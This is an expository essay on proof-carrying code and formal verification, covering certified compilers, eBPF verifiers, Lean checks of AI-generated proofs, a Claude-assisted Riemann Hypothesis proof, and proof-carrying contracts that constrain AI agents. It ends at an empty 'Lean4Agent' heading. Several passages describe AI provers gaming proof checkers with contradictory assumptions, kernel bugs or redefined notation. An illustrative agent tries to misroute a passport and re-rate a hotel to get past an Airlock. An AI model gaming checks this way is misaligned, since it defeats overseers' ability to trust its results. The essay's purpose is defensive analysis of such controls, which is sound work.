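Few people write machine code by hand, so a proof about source code is useful only if it still holds for the compiled program. Two kinds of compiler can ensure this. A certified compiler comes with a proof, done once, that its output always behaves as the source program requires. A certifying compiler produces a new proof with each output. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, likens the certified compiler to a building firm that has passed a rigorous inspection, and the certifying compiler to a firm that delivers each house with documents showing it is sound.

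Someone who receives a program from a certifying compiler doesn't need to trust the compiler. If a compiler bug makes the program violate its specification, the proof will fail the check, provided that the checker and the specification are right. With a certified compiler, the recipient doesn't have to check a proof for each program, but does need to know that the producer used that compiler.

CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct in the proof assistant Coq, is the best-known certified compiler. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that the original development had about 35,000 lines of Coq, of which 13% was the compiler itself and the rest was specifications and proofs. Csmith, which generates tests for compilers, found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used open-source C compilers, and none in the verified parts of CompCert.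 This is good evidence that the proof has practical value, though the proof covers only those parts. Engineers have used CompCert to compile flight control software.

People who use CompCert accept machine code in advance, without a separate derivation for each program. They rely on a theorem that, for every source program s, if the compiler translates s into p, then p behaves as s requires. This differs from provability-based self-trust, which it resembles, because the theorem contains no provability predicate. Whether the compiler translates s into p is determined by running the compiler. Coq can prove the theorem by reasoning through the steps of the translation.

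The reflection principle would come in if the compiler applied any optimisation that it could prove correct in Coq. A general proof of that compiler would have to establish that whatever Coq proves about optimisations is true. By Löb's theorem, Coq could not prove this if it is consistent. (Compilers that compile themselves raise other issues.)

Cogent, a language for systems programming, has a certifying compiler that generates C code and a proof in Isabelle/HOL that this code is correct. The checked proof extends only to the C code, so a user still has to trust the compiler that turns it into machine code. CompCert or another certified compiler can cover that step.

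### seL4 and Cedar

seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a correctness proof in Isabelle/HOL. Ringer and colleagues put the initial effort at about 20 person-years, and by 2014 the specifications and proofs had reached 480,000 lines. The four questions have simple answers here. The accepted item is a program, the ground is a full derivation, Isabelle's checker examines all of it, and people vouch for Isabelle. When seL4 is running, it handles a request by executing its code. It does not search for proofs or act on them, so its correctness theorem makes no claim about what Isabelle can prove.

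Cedar, Amazon's language for stating who may access what, has two implementations that need to be judged separately. One is a model written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Developers can prove properties of this model, such as that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule permitting it. The other implementation, which customers use, is written in Rust. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, reports that Amazon runs both on about 100 million random inputs every night and releases a version only when they agree.

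The Lean model therefore has proofs, but Amazon accepts the production program on the basis of tests. The tests are unusually good because the model supplies the right answer for any input. If the two programs disagreed on one in a billion of the random inputs, one night of tests would have about a 10% chance of finding the bug, and a month of tests about 95%. But the tests would never find a bug that appears only on inputs the generator doesn't produce. Calling Cedar "formally verified" without saying which implementation is meant obscures the fact that the proofs are about the Lean model.

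Slides from the Lean developers describe two projects that narrow the gap between what is proved and what runs. In Microsoft's effort to verify its cryptographic library SymCrypt, a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, and engineers prove theorems about the translation. They therefore have to trust Aeneas to translate the code correctly. Amazon uses the other project, SampCert, to add privacy-protecting random noise to data. SampCert has over 12,000 lines of Lean proof, but Amazon has to trust a custom program that extracts the code it runs.

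### Supplied proofs in the Linux kernel

The BSD Packet Filter, the slow competitor in the 1996 experiment, has had far more influence on operating systems than proof-carrying code. Its descendant eBPF is now the standard way to extend the Linux kernel, according to *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025). Linux checks each eBPF program before running it, using a component called the verifier. The verifier analyses the program itself, for instance by working out a range of possible values for each register, and does not check supplied proofs. The Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab (2024) calls the verifier the world's most widely used program of its type.

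Because the analysis is approximate, the verifier rejects some safe programs. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2021) proposed that applications supply proofs instead, with only a proof checker inside the kernel. Researchers have since built several similar systems. In *VEP* (2025), for example, programmers annotate their code, and the system then checks proofs about the compiled program.

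The BCF design keeps the existing verifier and adds proofs where its analysis is too coarse. Sun submitted it to Linux developers in November 2025, in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. *Keel* (2026) gives an example in which a program writes two stack traces into an 800-byte buffer. The verifier calculates that the second write might reach byte 1,600, so it rejects the program. Under BCF, software outside the kernel can send a certificate that rules this out. The certificate assumes that the required bound fails and derives a contradiction in 33 steps, each using one of 50 fixed rules. It takes up 852 bytes, and Sun's limit for a proof is 8 megabytes.

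BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines of C, and a single bug in it could compromise the whole kernel. While formalising it, *Keel*'s developers found 13 bugs, including unsound rules and steps that the checker silently skipped. In response, they built a formally verified checker. Its soundness theorem says that if the checker accepts a certificate, the condition holds. Trust is again relative here, because the theorem is proved in a separate logic that is richer than the 50 rules.

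The verifier that analyses programs itself is clearly in production, but there is no clear evidence that Linux has adopted any of the proof-checking systems. BCF was submitted as a request for comments, and nine days later one of eBPF's maintainers began a question to Sun with "This is not a review yet." A proposal for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference describes another certificate language, which its developers are still designing.

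### Agents that exchange proved code

Chlipala suggests applying proof-carrying code to AI agents that learn by copying software modules from one another. An agent could install a new skill immediately instead of training for it, but the module might be malicious or contain a rare bug. A signature confirms only where the module came from. Chlipala cites a popular JavaScript package, event-stream, whose new maintainer inserted a vulnerability that took effect only in certain circumstances involving bitcoin. The sender would instead attach a proof that the module meets the receiver's requirements, and the receiver would check the proof before installing the module. Agents could then buy improvements even from competitors they distrusted.

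Chlipala describes three kinds of requirement for a module. Functional correctness specifies exactly what the module should compute. Isolation means that it does not interfere with the rest of the system, for example by touching memory it has no right to use. Side-channel security means that it does not leak information through, for example, the time a calculation takes. Researchers have built substantial prototypes for all three, but Chlipala's essay reports no experiment with agents exchanging skills. He also warns that choosing the right specification remains hard. This would limit the proposal a good deal, because many useful skills have no obvious formal specification. For instance, a proof that a negotiation module stays within its own memory is no evidence that it negotiates well.

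For an ordinary skill, such as sorting or compressing data, the receiver checks one proof about one program, as the operating system did in 1996. Neither agent has to prove that its own logic is sound. But if the skill were a program that acts on whatever it can prove in the receiver's logic, Löb's theorem would apply to the attached proof, as it did to the agent that wanted to hand its wallet to a successor.

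## Judging theorems and code produced by AI provers

An AI prover connects a language model to a proof assistant. Like the code producer in proof-carrying code, the model supplies a derivation that a separate program checks, so nobody has to trust the model. Many AI provers use Lean, the language of Amazon's Cedar model. Lean's own timeline lists gold and silver results for two of them, Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed Prover, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

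### One theorem through the loop

Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that 0 + x = x for every whole number x. Axiom A1 from the first section, x + 0 = x, doesn't cover this because the zero is on the other side.

The loop starts when a mathematician, or another model, writes a claim in Lean and leaves a gap where the proof should go. The language model then fills the gap with a candidate proof. If the claim is 0 + x = x, its first attempt might be the one-word proof "rfl", which works when both sides compute to the same result. Lean can reduce x + 0 to x, but it can't reduce 0 + x without a specific value for x, so it returns an error message showing the mismatch.

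The prover adds this message to the model's input and asks for another attempt. The model now uses induction. For x = 0 the claim is 0 + 0 = 0, which is an instance of A1. For the next number, A2 turns 0 + Sx into S(0 + x), which equals Sx by the assumption that the claim holds for x. Lean accepts the proof and the loop ends. On a hard theorem, a prover may repeat this loop thousands of times and split the theorem into lemmas that it proves separately.

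Lean checks a proof in two stages, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* explains. First, the elaborator, which is large and extensible, translates what the model wrote, including its shortcuts, into a bare derivation. Then the small kernel checks that derivation step by step. Most of the error messages that help the model come from the elaborator, but only the kernel determines whether the derivation is valid.

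The same verdict can be used to train the model. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 for any other. The training method compares each attempt with others at the same theorem. If Lean accepts 4 attempts out of 32, the average reward is 0.125. The accepted attempts are 0.875 above average and the rest are 0.125 below, so training makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely. If all 32 fail, there is no difference to learn from, so theorems of moderate difficulty are the most useful for training.

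This reward favours whatever the checking software accepts, even by mistake. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's forum that an AI might exploit quirks of Lean to make a proof look believable when it isn't. The trick could be as sophisticated as exploiting a bug in the kernel or as simple as placing contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, before the theorem. He added that this had been rare so far.

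The kernel examines only the derivation, so the model's confidence does not affect the outcome. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the worry that one computer is marking another's homework, and replies that Lean's checker follows literal rules, whereas a language model is statistical. The worry would be justified if a second language model read the argument and declared it correct, because the system would then be accepting the result without a derivation. With a kernel, the system uses explicit-proof acceptance, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

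### How to accept a machine-found proof

Lean's reference manual separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group. This is sensible even if there is no intent to deceive, because a search that tries thousands of candidates and keeps whatever passes is quite likely to find a loophole if there is one.

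The manual, together with the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, leads to this procedure:

1. **Read the statement and every definition it uses.** Someone can define a complicated formula, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, although it isn't the Riemann Hypothesis. Lean also lets users redefine the whole numbers or addition, so a familiar-looking formula may have an unfamiliar meaning.
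2. **Build the whole project.** The project has to fix the versions of Lean and its libraries so that other people can repeat the build. The file with the main theorem has to be part of the build, or Lean never checks it.
3. **List the axioms.** The command "#print axioms" shows everything that a theorem assumes, including what its lemmas assume. The list should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms, "propext", "Classical.choice" and "Quot.sound".
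4. **Recheck outside the process that produced the proof.** This guards against code that tampers with Lean while Lean is building the project.
5. **Run an independent kernel.** A bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another that different people wrote in a different language.

The third step matters because Lean allows unfinished proofs. A writer can put the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, which Lean then treats as an axiom called "sorryAx". An editor can show that a theorem has a proof even when one of its lemmas has none. Another warning sign is "Lean.trustCompiler", which means the proof relies on the result of running compiled code. This adds the compiler to the trusted base, and external checkers can't confirm the result. Rute wouldn't rule out all extra axioms, since one might stand for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise. But he estimates that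 each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

Rechecking is hard because a Lean library can contain programs that run during the build, and such a program could add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by running the stored build results through the kernel again. A determined attacker could still corrupt the stored files, or take over the computer during the build and change the statement that users believe they are checking.

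Lean's *Comparator* describes a tool for that situation. Before building any untrusted code, the person who wants the proof writes the statement in their own file, called the challenge. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the derivation as plain data. It then confirms that the challenge and the submission use the same definitions in the statement, checks the axioms, and replays the derivation in Lean's kernel. Comparator would reject a submission that redefined addition to make 2 + 2 = 5 provable, because its definitions would not match those in the challenge.

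Comparator can also run nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. The result is then reliable if either kernel is correct, because a false proof would have to get past both. Another option is Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that the checker can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Running several kernels does not protect against a flaw in the logic they all implement or a mistake in the challenge.

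A correct theorem statement is not enough when solvers must define part of it themselves. For example, a contest might ask solvers to settle a conjecture by defining an answer, which the organisers expect to be "true" or "false", and proving that the conjecture is equivalent to it. A solver could instead define the answer as the conjecture itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires a further check whenever a solver supplies a definition.

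### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. The function is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed.

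Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, but no conventional paper. He wrote in the note that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nobody could therefore accept the proof by relying on its author's understanding.

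Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Is the statement right? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? In a joint statement on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in the proof's favour. The Lean FRO (the non-profit that develops Lean) and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement. The full text appears in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026).

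The statement was the easy part to check, because it was already in Mathlib and Alpöge hadn't written it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work that included it. The statement is that if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even integer, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib had to supply one. The reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ. Loeffler and Stoll's project used its definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and a serious mistake in them would probably have spoiled that proof.

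For the second question, dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. For the third, the communities put the hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. For the remaining question, about the derivation itself, the joint statement lists several checkers that had accepted the export, including Lean's official kernel. These checks ran on plain data, so malicious code in the library could not affect them.

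The joint statement adds that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that, assuming set theory, they will never accept a false proof. These soundness proofs address the concern that Lean's logic might itself be flawed, which running more ordinary kernels cannot do. The trust they provide is relative, because the trusted base then includes set theory and whatever software checked the two soundness proofs.

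Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log of the checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Xataka adds that an isolated rebuild at MIT produced a byte-for-byte identical file, and that nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes using 80 threads. Lean4Lean also accepted every file.

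*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Lean's own kernel was still rechecking the full export on 22 November, although the joint statement of the previous day had listed that kernel among the checkers that had finished. The two sources may mean different runs, since unwire.hk reports that the kernel had already replayed all the files. The discrepancy makes little difference to the case for the proof, because other kernels had accepted the complete export and a false proof would have needed to exploit a flaw in each of them.

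Sutherland's log also covers a more general result, which applies to all Dirichlet L-functions, a family related to the zeta function. The proof does not apply to the wider families that mathematicians sometimes include in "the generalised Riemann Hypothesis". The communities' joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. He has also released a draft explaining the methods.

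The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, instead requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was delighted to see a solution but a little disappointed that an AI had produced it, and pointed out that nobody yet fully understands the proof. Lean's check gives very strong grounds for believing the theorem, but it doesn't provide that understanding.

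### OpenAI's manuscripts and the Stacks Project

In October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mehta gives the number as 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, while The Next Web (2026) gives 722 in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors.

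"OpenAI's mathematical results" is therefore too broad a category to accept or reject as a whole. If a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, a reader can follow the five steps, making sure that the Lean theorem is the manuscript's main claim and not just one of its lemmas. Otherwise, a mathematician needs to check the model's written argument, however good it may be.

The release also includes a result about a region of the complex plane where the zeta function has no zeros. The Riemann Hypothesis rules out zeros to the right of the line with real part 1/2, so a claim that a region to the right of that line has no zeros now follows from Alpöge's theorem. A reader can therefore accept such a claim even if the manuscript's own argument is faulty.

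Mehta reports an announcement by Axiom Math, a start-up valued at $1.6 billion, that its AI agents had translated the Stacks Project into about 16 million lines of Lean. The Stacks Project is an open reference work on algebraic geometry and related subjects, which Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. It has roughly 7,654 pages, so the translation averages some 2,000 lines a page. The company gave the agents a loose hierarchy and let them find tasks to do in parallel.

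The two libraries are almost the same size, but the Stacks translation is much harder to judge. For the Riemann Hypothesis, people only had to read one short statement and the definitions behind it. Alpöge's library may contain thousands of strange intermediate definitions, but they don't matter because the kernel has checked that the final theorem follows. Axiom's library is meant to be a foundation for other work, so its users need every definition and theorem to match the original, and a kernel can't check a Lean definition against a page of English.

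The connections between results provide some evidence that the translation is faithful, because a wrong definition will often make a later theorem impossible to prove. But a wrong definition can also make later theorems too easy to prove. For example, if a definition accidentally describes something that cannot exist, every claim about all such things is true. So although the kernel can check whether the Lean proofs behind Axiom's claim to have verified the Stacks Project are valid, algebraic geometers have to judge whether the translation is faithful.

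Axiom Math also offers proof checking as a service. Its *comparator* documentation describes a command that takes a formal statement and a proposed proof, runs Lean's comparator on them and returns the names of the theorems that passed. This is useful when a customer already has the right formal statement.

### Code that a model writes and proves

A prover can also write a program and prove that it meets a specification. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a non-empty list. The specification might be that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. The prover has to write the code and prove that it meets this specification for every non-empty list.

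Verina, which Ye, Yan and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. It scores models separately on writing the code, writing the specification from a description in ordinary language, and proving that the code meets the specification. With one attempt at each task, the best model in the original results, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks and adequate specifications for 51.0%, but completed only 3.6% of the proofs.

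*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) supplies the specification and asks for code with a proof. "Vericoding" is the name it gives to this task, in contrast to "vibe coding", in which people accept a model's code without checking it closely. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages, and the success rates for general-purpose models of the time differed widely:

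| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The three sets contain different problems, so the table is not a strict comparison of languages. Success also depends on different checks. In Lean, the kernel checks a complete derivation. Dafny and Verus translate the program into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver, which does much of the proving. This makes the model's job easier, but normally no small kernel checks a derivation afterwards, so the user has to trust the translation and the solver, both large programs.

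Verina's tasks are small and self-contained, whereas real projects have their own definitions and lemmas spread over many files. VeriSoftBench, from 2026, uses 500 proof obligations from existing open-source verification projects in Lean, and a model has to prove each one using the surrounding project. Provers specialised in Mathlib-style mathematics did not transfer well to these tasks, so a high score on competition problems is weak evidence that a prover can verify software.

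The 2025 scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. In the talk *Lean*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct. De Moura has an interest in Lean's success, and a few striking projects don't show how often such attempts fail. Still, this project is much larger than one would expect from a score of 3.6%.

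According to slides from Lean, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Lean to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. The proof is 39,000 lines long. Claude repaired broken proofs, adapted patterns from one case to the next and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

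The slides also describe Anneal, a tool from a Google team for "unsafe" Rust, the part of the language where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety. Developers write Lean specifications in the comments of their code. In a demonstration, Google's coding agent Antigravity wrote such code and proved it sound. For operations that Lean can't inspect, a developer can state as an axiom what the operation requires and what it guarantees. Anyone accepting code from the agent should read those axioms first, because a false one could let the agent prove that a faulty program is safe.

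## Judging agents that must prove each action safe

A proof about a program can cover every input because the program is fixed before it runs. But an AI agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one, and an email or a web page can change its plans. Some designs from 2026 therefore require a proof for each action, as the wallet with a budget of 100 did, and prove nothing about the agent itself.

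Proof-Carrying Contracts, by Ciliberto and colleagues, is the most detailed of these designs. It applies the idea of proof-carrying code to agents that make payments, book hotels and send documents.

### The travel contract

A family wants a three-night trip and a visa, and its agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange both. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which might favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The two sides sign a formal contract with three clauses that must hold at every instant:

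- The agency's agent commits at most 2,000 EUR, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The contract also sets a goal of a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. The family deposits 300 EUR in escrow, separately from the travel budget, and the agency receives it once its agent proves the goal has been met. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the deposit back.

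No formula defines a good hotel, so the parties use a language model as their expert. At signing, they fix the model and its prompt and agree to count its ratings, which are based on photos and reviews, as true.

A program called the Airlock enforces the contract. It holds the deposit and the passport and runs the agency's agent in a sandbox. The agent can affect the outside world only by calling the tools listed in the contract. Before signing, both sides verify which software the Airlock is running, so it doesn't matter who hosts it. Each tool call must include a Lean proof that the call complies with the contract.

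In the illustration that Ciliberto and colleagues give, the agency's agent is not very honest:

| What the agent requests | Relevant facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays a commission, for 260 EUR | No rating yet | Rejected |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere | The expert gives it 5 | Rating recorded |
| Rate it again, hoping for better | A rating already exists | Still 5 |
| Book Hotel Aurora for 900 EUR | Rated 8, nothing spent so far | Booked |
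| Send the passport to an address from an email | Not the consulate | Rejected |
| Collect the 300 EUR | The visa is pending | Rejected |
| Collect the 300 EUR | All nights booked, visa granted | Paid |

The Airlock rejects those calls because the statements the agent would have to prove are false, not because it detects the conflict of interest or recognises the email as an attack. It also pays the agency without asking the family for approval, so the family cannot withhold the money after the agent has done the work.

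### How the Airlock forms the obligation

The contract describes the situation as a state s, which includes the money committed, the ratings and the bookings. C(s) means that s satisfies every clause. View(s) is the part of s that the agent can see, which excludes the contents of the passport.

Each tool has a model, D(i, s, s′), which holds when state s′ may occur while the tool runs on input i, starting from state s. The model has to include intermediate states, failures and outside changes, such as a price rising during the call.

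When the agent requests a call with input i after seeing the view v, the Airlock writes the proof obligation. The agent must prove two things for every state s in which the contract is running, C(s) holds and View(s) = v:

- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′.
- For every s′, if D(i, s, s′) holds, then C(s′) holds.

For Hotel Aurora, the committed total during the call is either 0 or 900 EUR, depending on whether the Airlock has recorded the booking yet. Both totals are under 2,000, and the rating is 8, so the clauses hold either way. Two more nights at 500 EUR each would bring the total to 1,900. A second night at 1,150 EUR could bring it to 2,050, which would make the obligation false.

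The obligation requires at least one s′ to exist because the clauses would hold trivially if a model included no states for some call. The contract uses this requirement to restrict the tool that pays the agency. That tool's model includes no states unless the goal holds, so the agent can't prove the obligation for a payment while the visa is pending.

The Airlock writes the statement itself because an agent could otherwise prove an easier one. Ciliberto and colleagues note that agents have exploited this kind of weakness in a Lean submission system by changing what the notation meant.

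If the proof fails, nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message. It can then repair the proof, try a different action or ask a specialised prover for help. A safe call can be rejected if the agent fails to find a proof.

### What happens while the agent is thinking

Finding a proof takes time, and the situation may change meanwhile. The Airlock therefore runs its own control steps between the agent's calls. These steps can wait, correct a problem or end the contract.

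In each request, the agent names the view it used and the number of control steps its proof allows for. A request that uses view 40 and allows six steps can run as late as step 46, if no other tool call has run since view 40. The proof must show that the call would be safe in any state those steps could produce.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate control steps with an agent that runs cloud computing jobs on a budget. Suppose the budget is 100 EUR, the bill has reached 80 EUR, the jobs cost at most 2 EUR a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes. The contract keeps enough in reserve to stop the jobs, and 80 + 2 × 5 = 90 EUR is within budget. But if the Airlock waited another 10 minutes before stopping them, the bill could reach 80 + 2 × 15 = 110 EUR, so the control step stops them now.

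### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem is that once the contract has started, its clauses hold at every instant until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The proof goes through the operations in order. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses. Each later operation is either a control step, for which the contract includes a proof from the start, or a tool call with an accepted proof. Either way, every state the operation can reach satisfies the clauses, so the next operation also starts from such a state.

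A contract like the family's can end in only three ways. It is void if the conditions for starting it don't hold, settled if the agent proves the goal, or terminated if a control step finds a reason to end it. If it has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. But no theorem guarantees that the family gets a trip. An agent that does nothing breaks none of the clauses, and the Airlock returns the deposit after 30 days.

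These results depend on seven assumptions:

1. **Sound checking.** If the proof checker accepts a proof, the statement is true.
2. **Coverage.** The tool models include every state that the tools can actually produce.
3. **Initialisation and control.** The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and its control steps preserve them.
4. **Execution integrity.** The Airlock runs as designed and executes exactly the call whose proof it checked.
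5. **Fidelity.** The Airlock's records remain a correct description of the world.
6. **Adequacy.** If the records are correct and satisfy the clauses, the protection that the parties wanted holds in the world.
7. **Isolation.** The agent can affect the world and the Airlock only through the calls that the Airlock runs.

Assumptions 1 to 4 are enough to show that the recorded state satisfies the clauses. Fidelity and adequacy are needed to conclude anything about the family's actual money. For each payment, the Airlock records the maximum amount before it asks the payment provider to issue an instruction with that limit. If the provider never lets a charge exceed its limit, then

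actual charges ≤ limits issued ≤ amounts recorded ≤ 2,000 EUR.

The Airlock can be built to guarantee the middle inequality, and the clause guarantees the last. But the first depends on the payment provider, and a proof about the Airlock can't establish how the provider behaves. The validity of such proofs doesn't show that their models match the world.

Isolation allows the guarantee to cover every agent. If the agency's agent had its own copy of the family's card details, it could make a payment while the Airlock was downloading an email. A model of the download tool that left out this payment would be wrong, but including it would make the obligation impossible to prove. The same would be true of every other tool, so the Airlock would have to reject every call. The family's money still wouldn't be safe, because the agent could spend it without making a call.

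The Airlock therefore keeps the card details away from the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under isolation, anything that can happen during a call could also happen with the agent's own processes switched off. So engineers can check the tools once, without knowing which agent will use them or assuming that it is honest, competent or aligned with anyone's wishes.

Isolation is often incomplete because many agents send everything they see to a company that runs the underlying model. This doesn't expose the passport's contents, because the agent never sees them. The parties have to decide whether that company may receive other confidential information.

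The agent depends on the expert's rating in a different way. A hotel could write its description to get an undeserved 8 from the model. The proof for the booking would still be valid, because the contract concerns the recorded rating.

Ciliberto and colleagues report that they have formalised the definitions and theorems in Lean and published the code. They leave practical testing to future work, and the session with the dishonest agent is an illustration, not an experiment. They suggest measuring whether agents find proofs in time, what the whole system costs and how much useful work it completes. Measuring useful work matters because an Airlock that rejected every call would have a perfect safety record.

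The work of proving actions safe may be manageable for common tasks. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules that package tools with proved facts about them. For example, a payment module could include a lemma stating the most a payment can cost, which would reduce many proof obligations to simple arithmetic. A designer who combines modules has to show that running one doesn't cause changes that another's proofs exclude.

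### Proofs compared with fixed rules

A policy engine also checks each call before it runs, but it applies rules written in advance. For example, a rule might allow at most 600 EUR a night. Three nights then cost at most 1,800 EUR, which keeps the family within budget. But the rule would reject a first night at 900 EUR followed by two at 500 EUR, although the total of 1,900 EUR is also within budget.

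A better rule would add up the payments and compare the total with 2,000. A policy engine can easily do this without a proof from the agent. It can handle the other clauses in the travel contract the same way, since checking a recorded rating or a recipient is just as simple. The example therefore illustrates how Proof-Carrying Contracts works, but is weaker evidence that anyone needs it.

The case for requiring proofs is stronger when nobody can write an exact rule in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, for given tool models and a given view, any rule that admits only safe calls admits only calls whose obligations are true. If no program can decide which obligations are true, every safe rule a policy engine can apply must reject some safe calls. A proof checker only has to check the derivation the agent supplies, not decide whether the obligation is true, so an agent that finds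 a clever argument can use it.

Requiring proofs has a similar limitation, though. A true obligation may have no proof in Lean, or none that the agent can find before its request expires. So the agent may be able to do more under a good rule than under a proof requirement it can't meet in time.

The two approaches can also be combined. Once someone has proved that a rule admits only safe calls, that theorem supplies a proof of the obligation for every call the rule admits. An agent could use the rule for routine payments and look for a new proof only when the rule rejects a call.

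Some systems prove that the rules are enforced but not that the rules are sufficient. Ciliberto and colleagues describe FORGE, which applies logical rules to an agent's past actions and to external facts. It guarantees that the agent's calls obey the rules, but showing that this keeps the money or the documents safe requires a separate argument. Alignment Contracts, another design they discuss, has a machine-checked theorem that the events a monitor allows satisfy a contract about effects, budgets and disclosures. A program can always decide whether such a contract is satisfied, so the agent doesn't have to supply a proof. The theorem still depends on the monitor observing every relevant event.

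### The Lean-Agent Protocol

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, a system for financial firms. A compliance officer writes a policy in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover, translates it into Lean. When an agent tries to make a trade, a gateway intercepts the request, fills in the current figures and forms the statement that the trade complies. The trade goes ahead only if Lean proves the statement.

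Suppose the firm has 80 million dollars available, so the limit is 8 million. An order for 50,000 shares at 150 dollars costs 7.5 million and passes. At 200 dollars, the same order would cost 10 million, and the gateway would block it.

The agent supplies no proof here, so the gateway has to find one itself. Rashie and Rashi suggest using Lean's automation for this. In this respect the system resembles a policy engine that uses Lean to decide. If a rule only compares two numbers, a few lines of ordinary code would give the same answer. Lean would be more useful if the firm's rules interacted in complicated ways, but the automation would then be more likely to fail. The protocol treats every failure as a refutation, although failing to prove that a trade complies doesn't prove that it breaks the rules.

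The proofs also differ in what they cover. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that Rashie and Rashi's design has no argument covering every state that might occur during an action. If the share price rose from 150 to 165 dollars before the order went through, the trade would cost 8.25 million and exceed the limit. A tool model in Proof-Carrying Contracts would have to allow for that rise, and the agent would have to place a smaller order or set a maximum price.

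Rashie and Rashi claim that the system would make a firm "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations", which goes far beyond the evidence. The paper gives a three-phase plan and links to code and a demonstration, but it reports no test results for the protocol. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, the access-control language. Those tests timed the Lean model running as a program on an input, so they don't show how long Lean would take to find a proof about a trade.

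The plan's first phase is sensible. The system would check actions only after they had happened, and the firm would compare the system's verdicts with those of human reviewers. Before letting the gateway approve trades, the firm would learn how often Aristotle translates a policy wrongly.

### Lean4Agent

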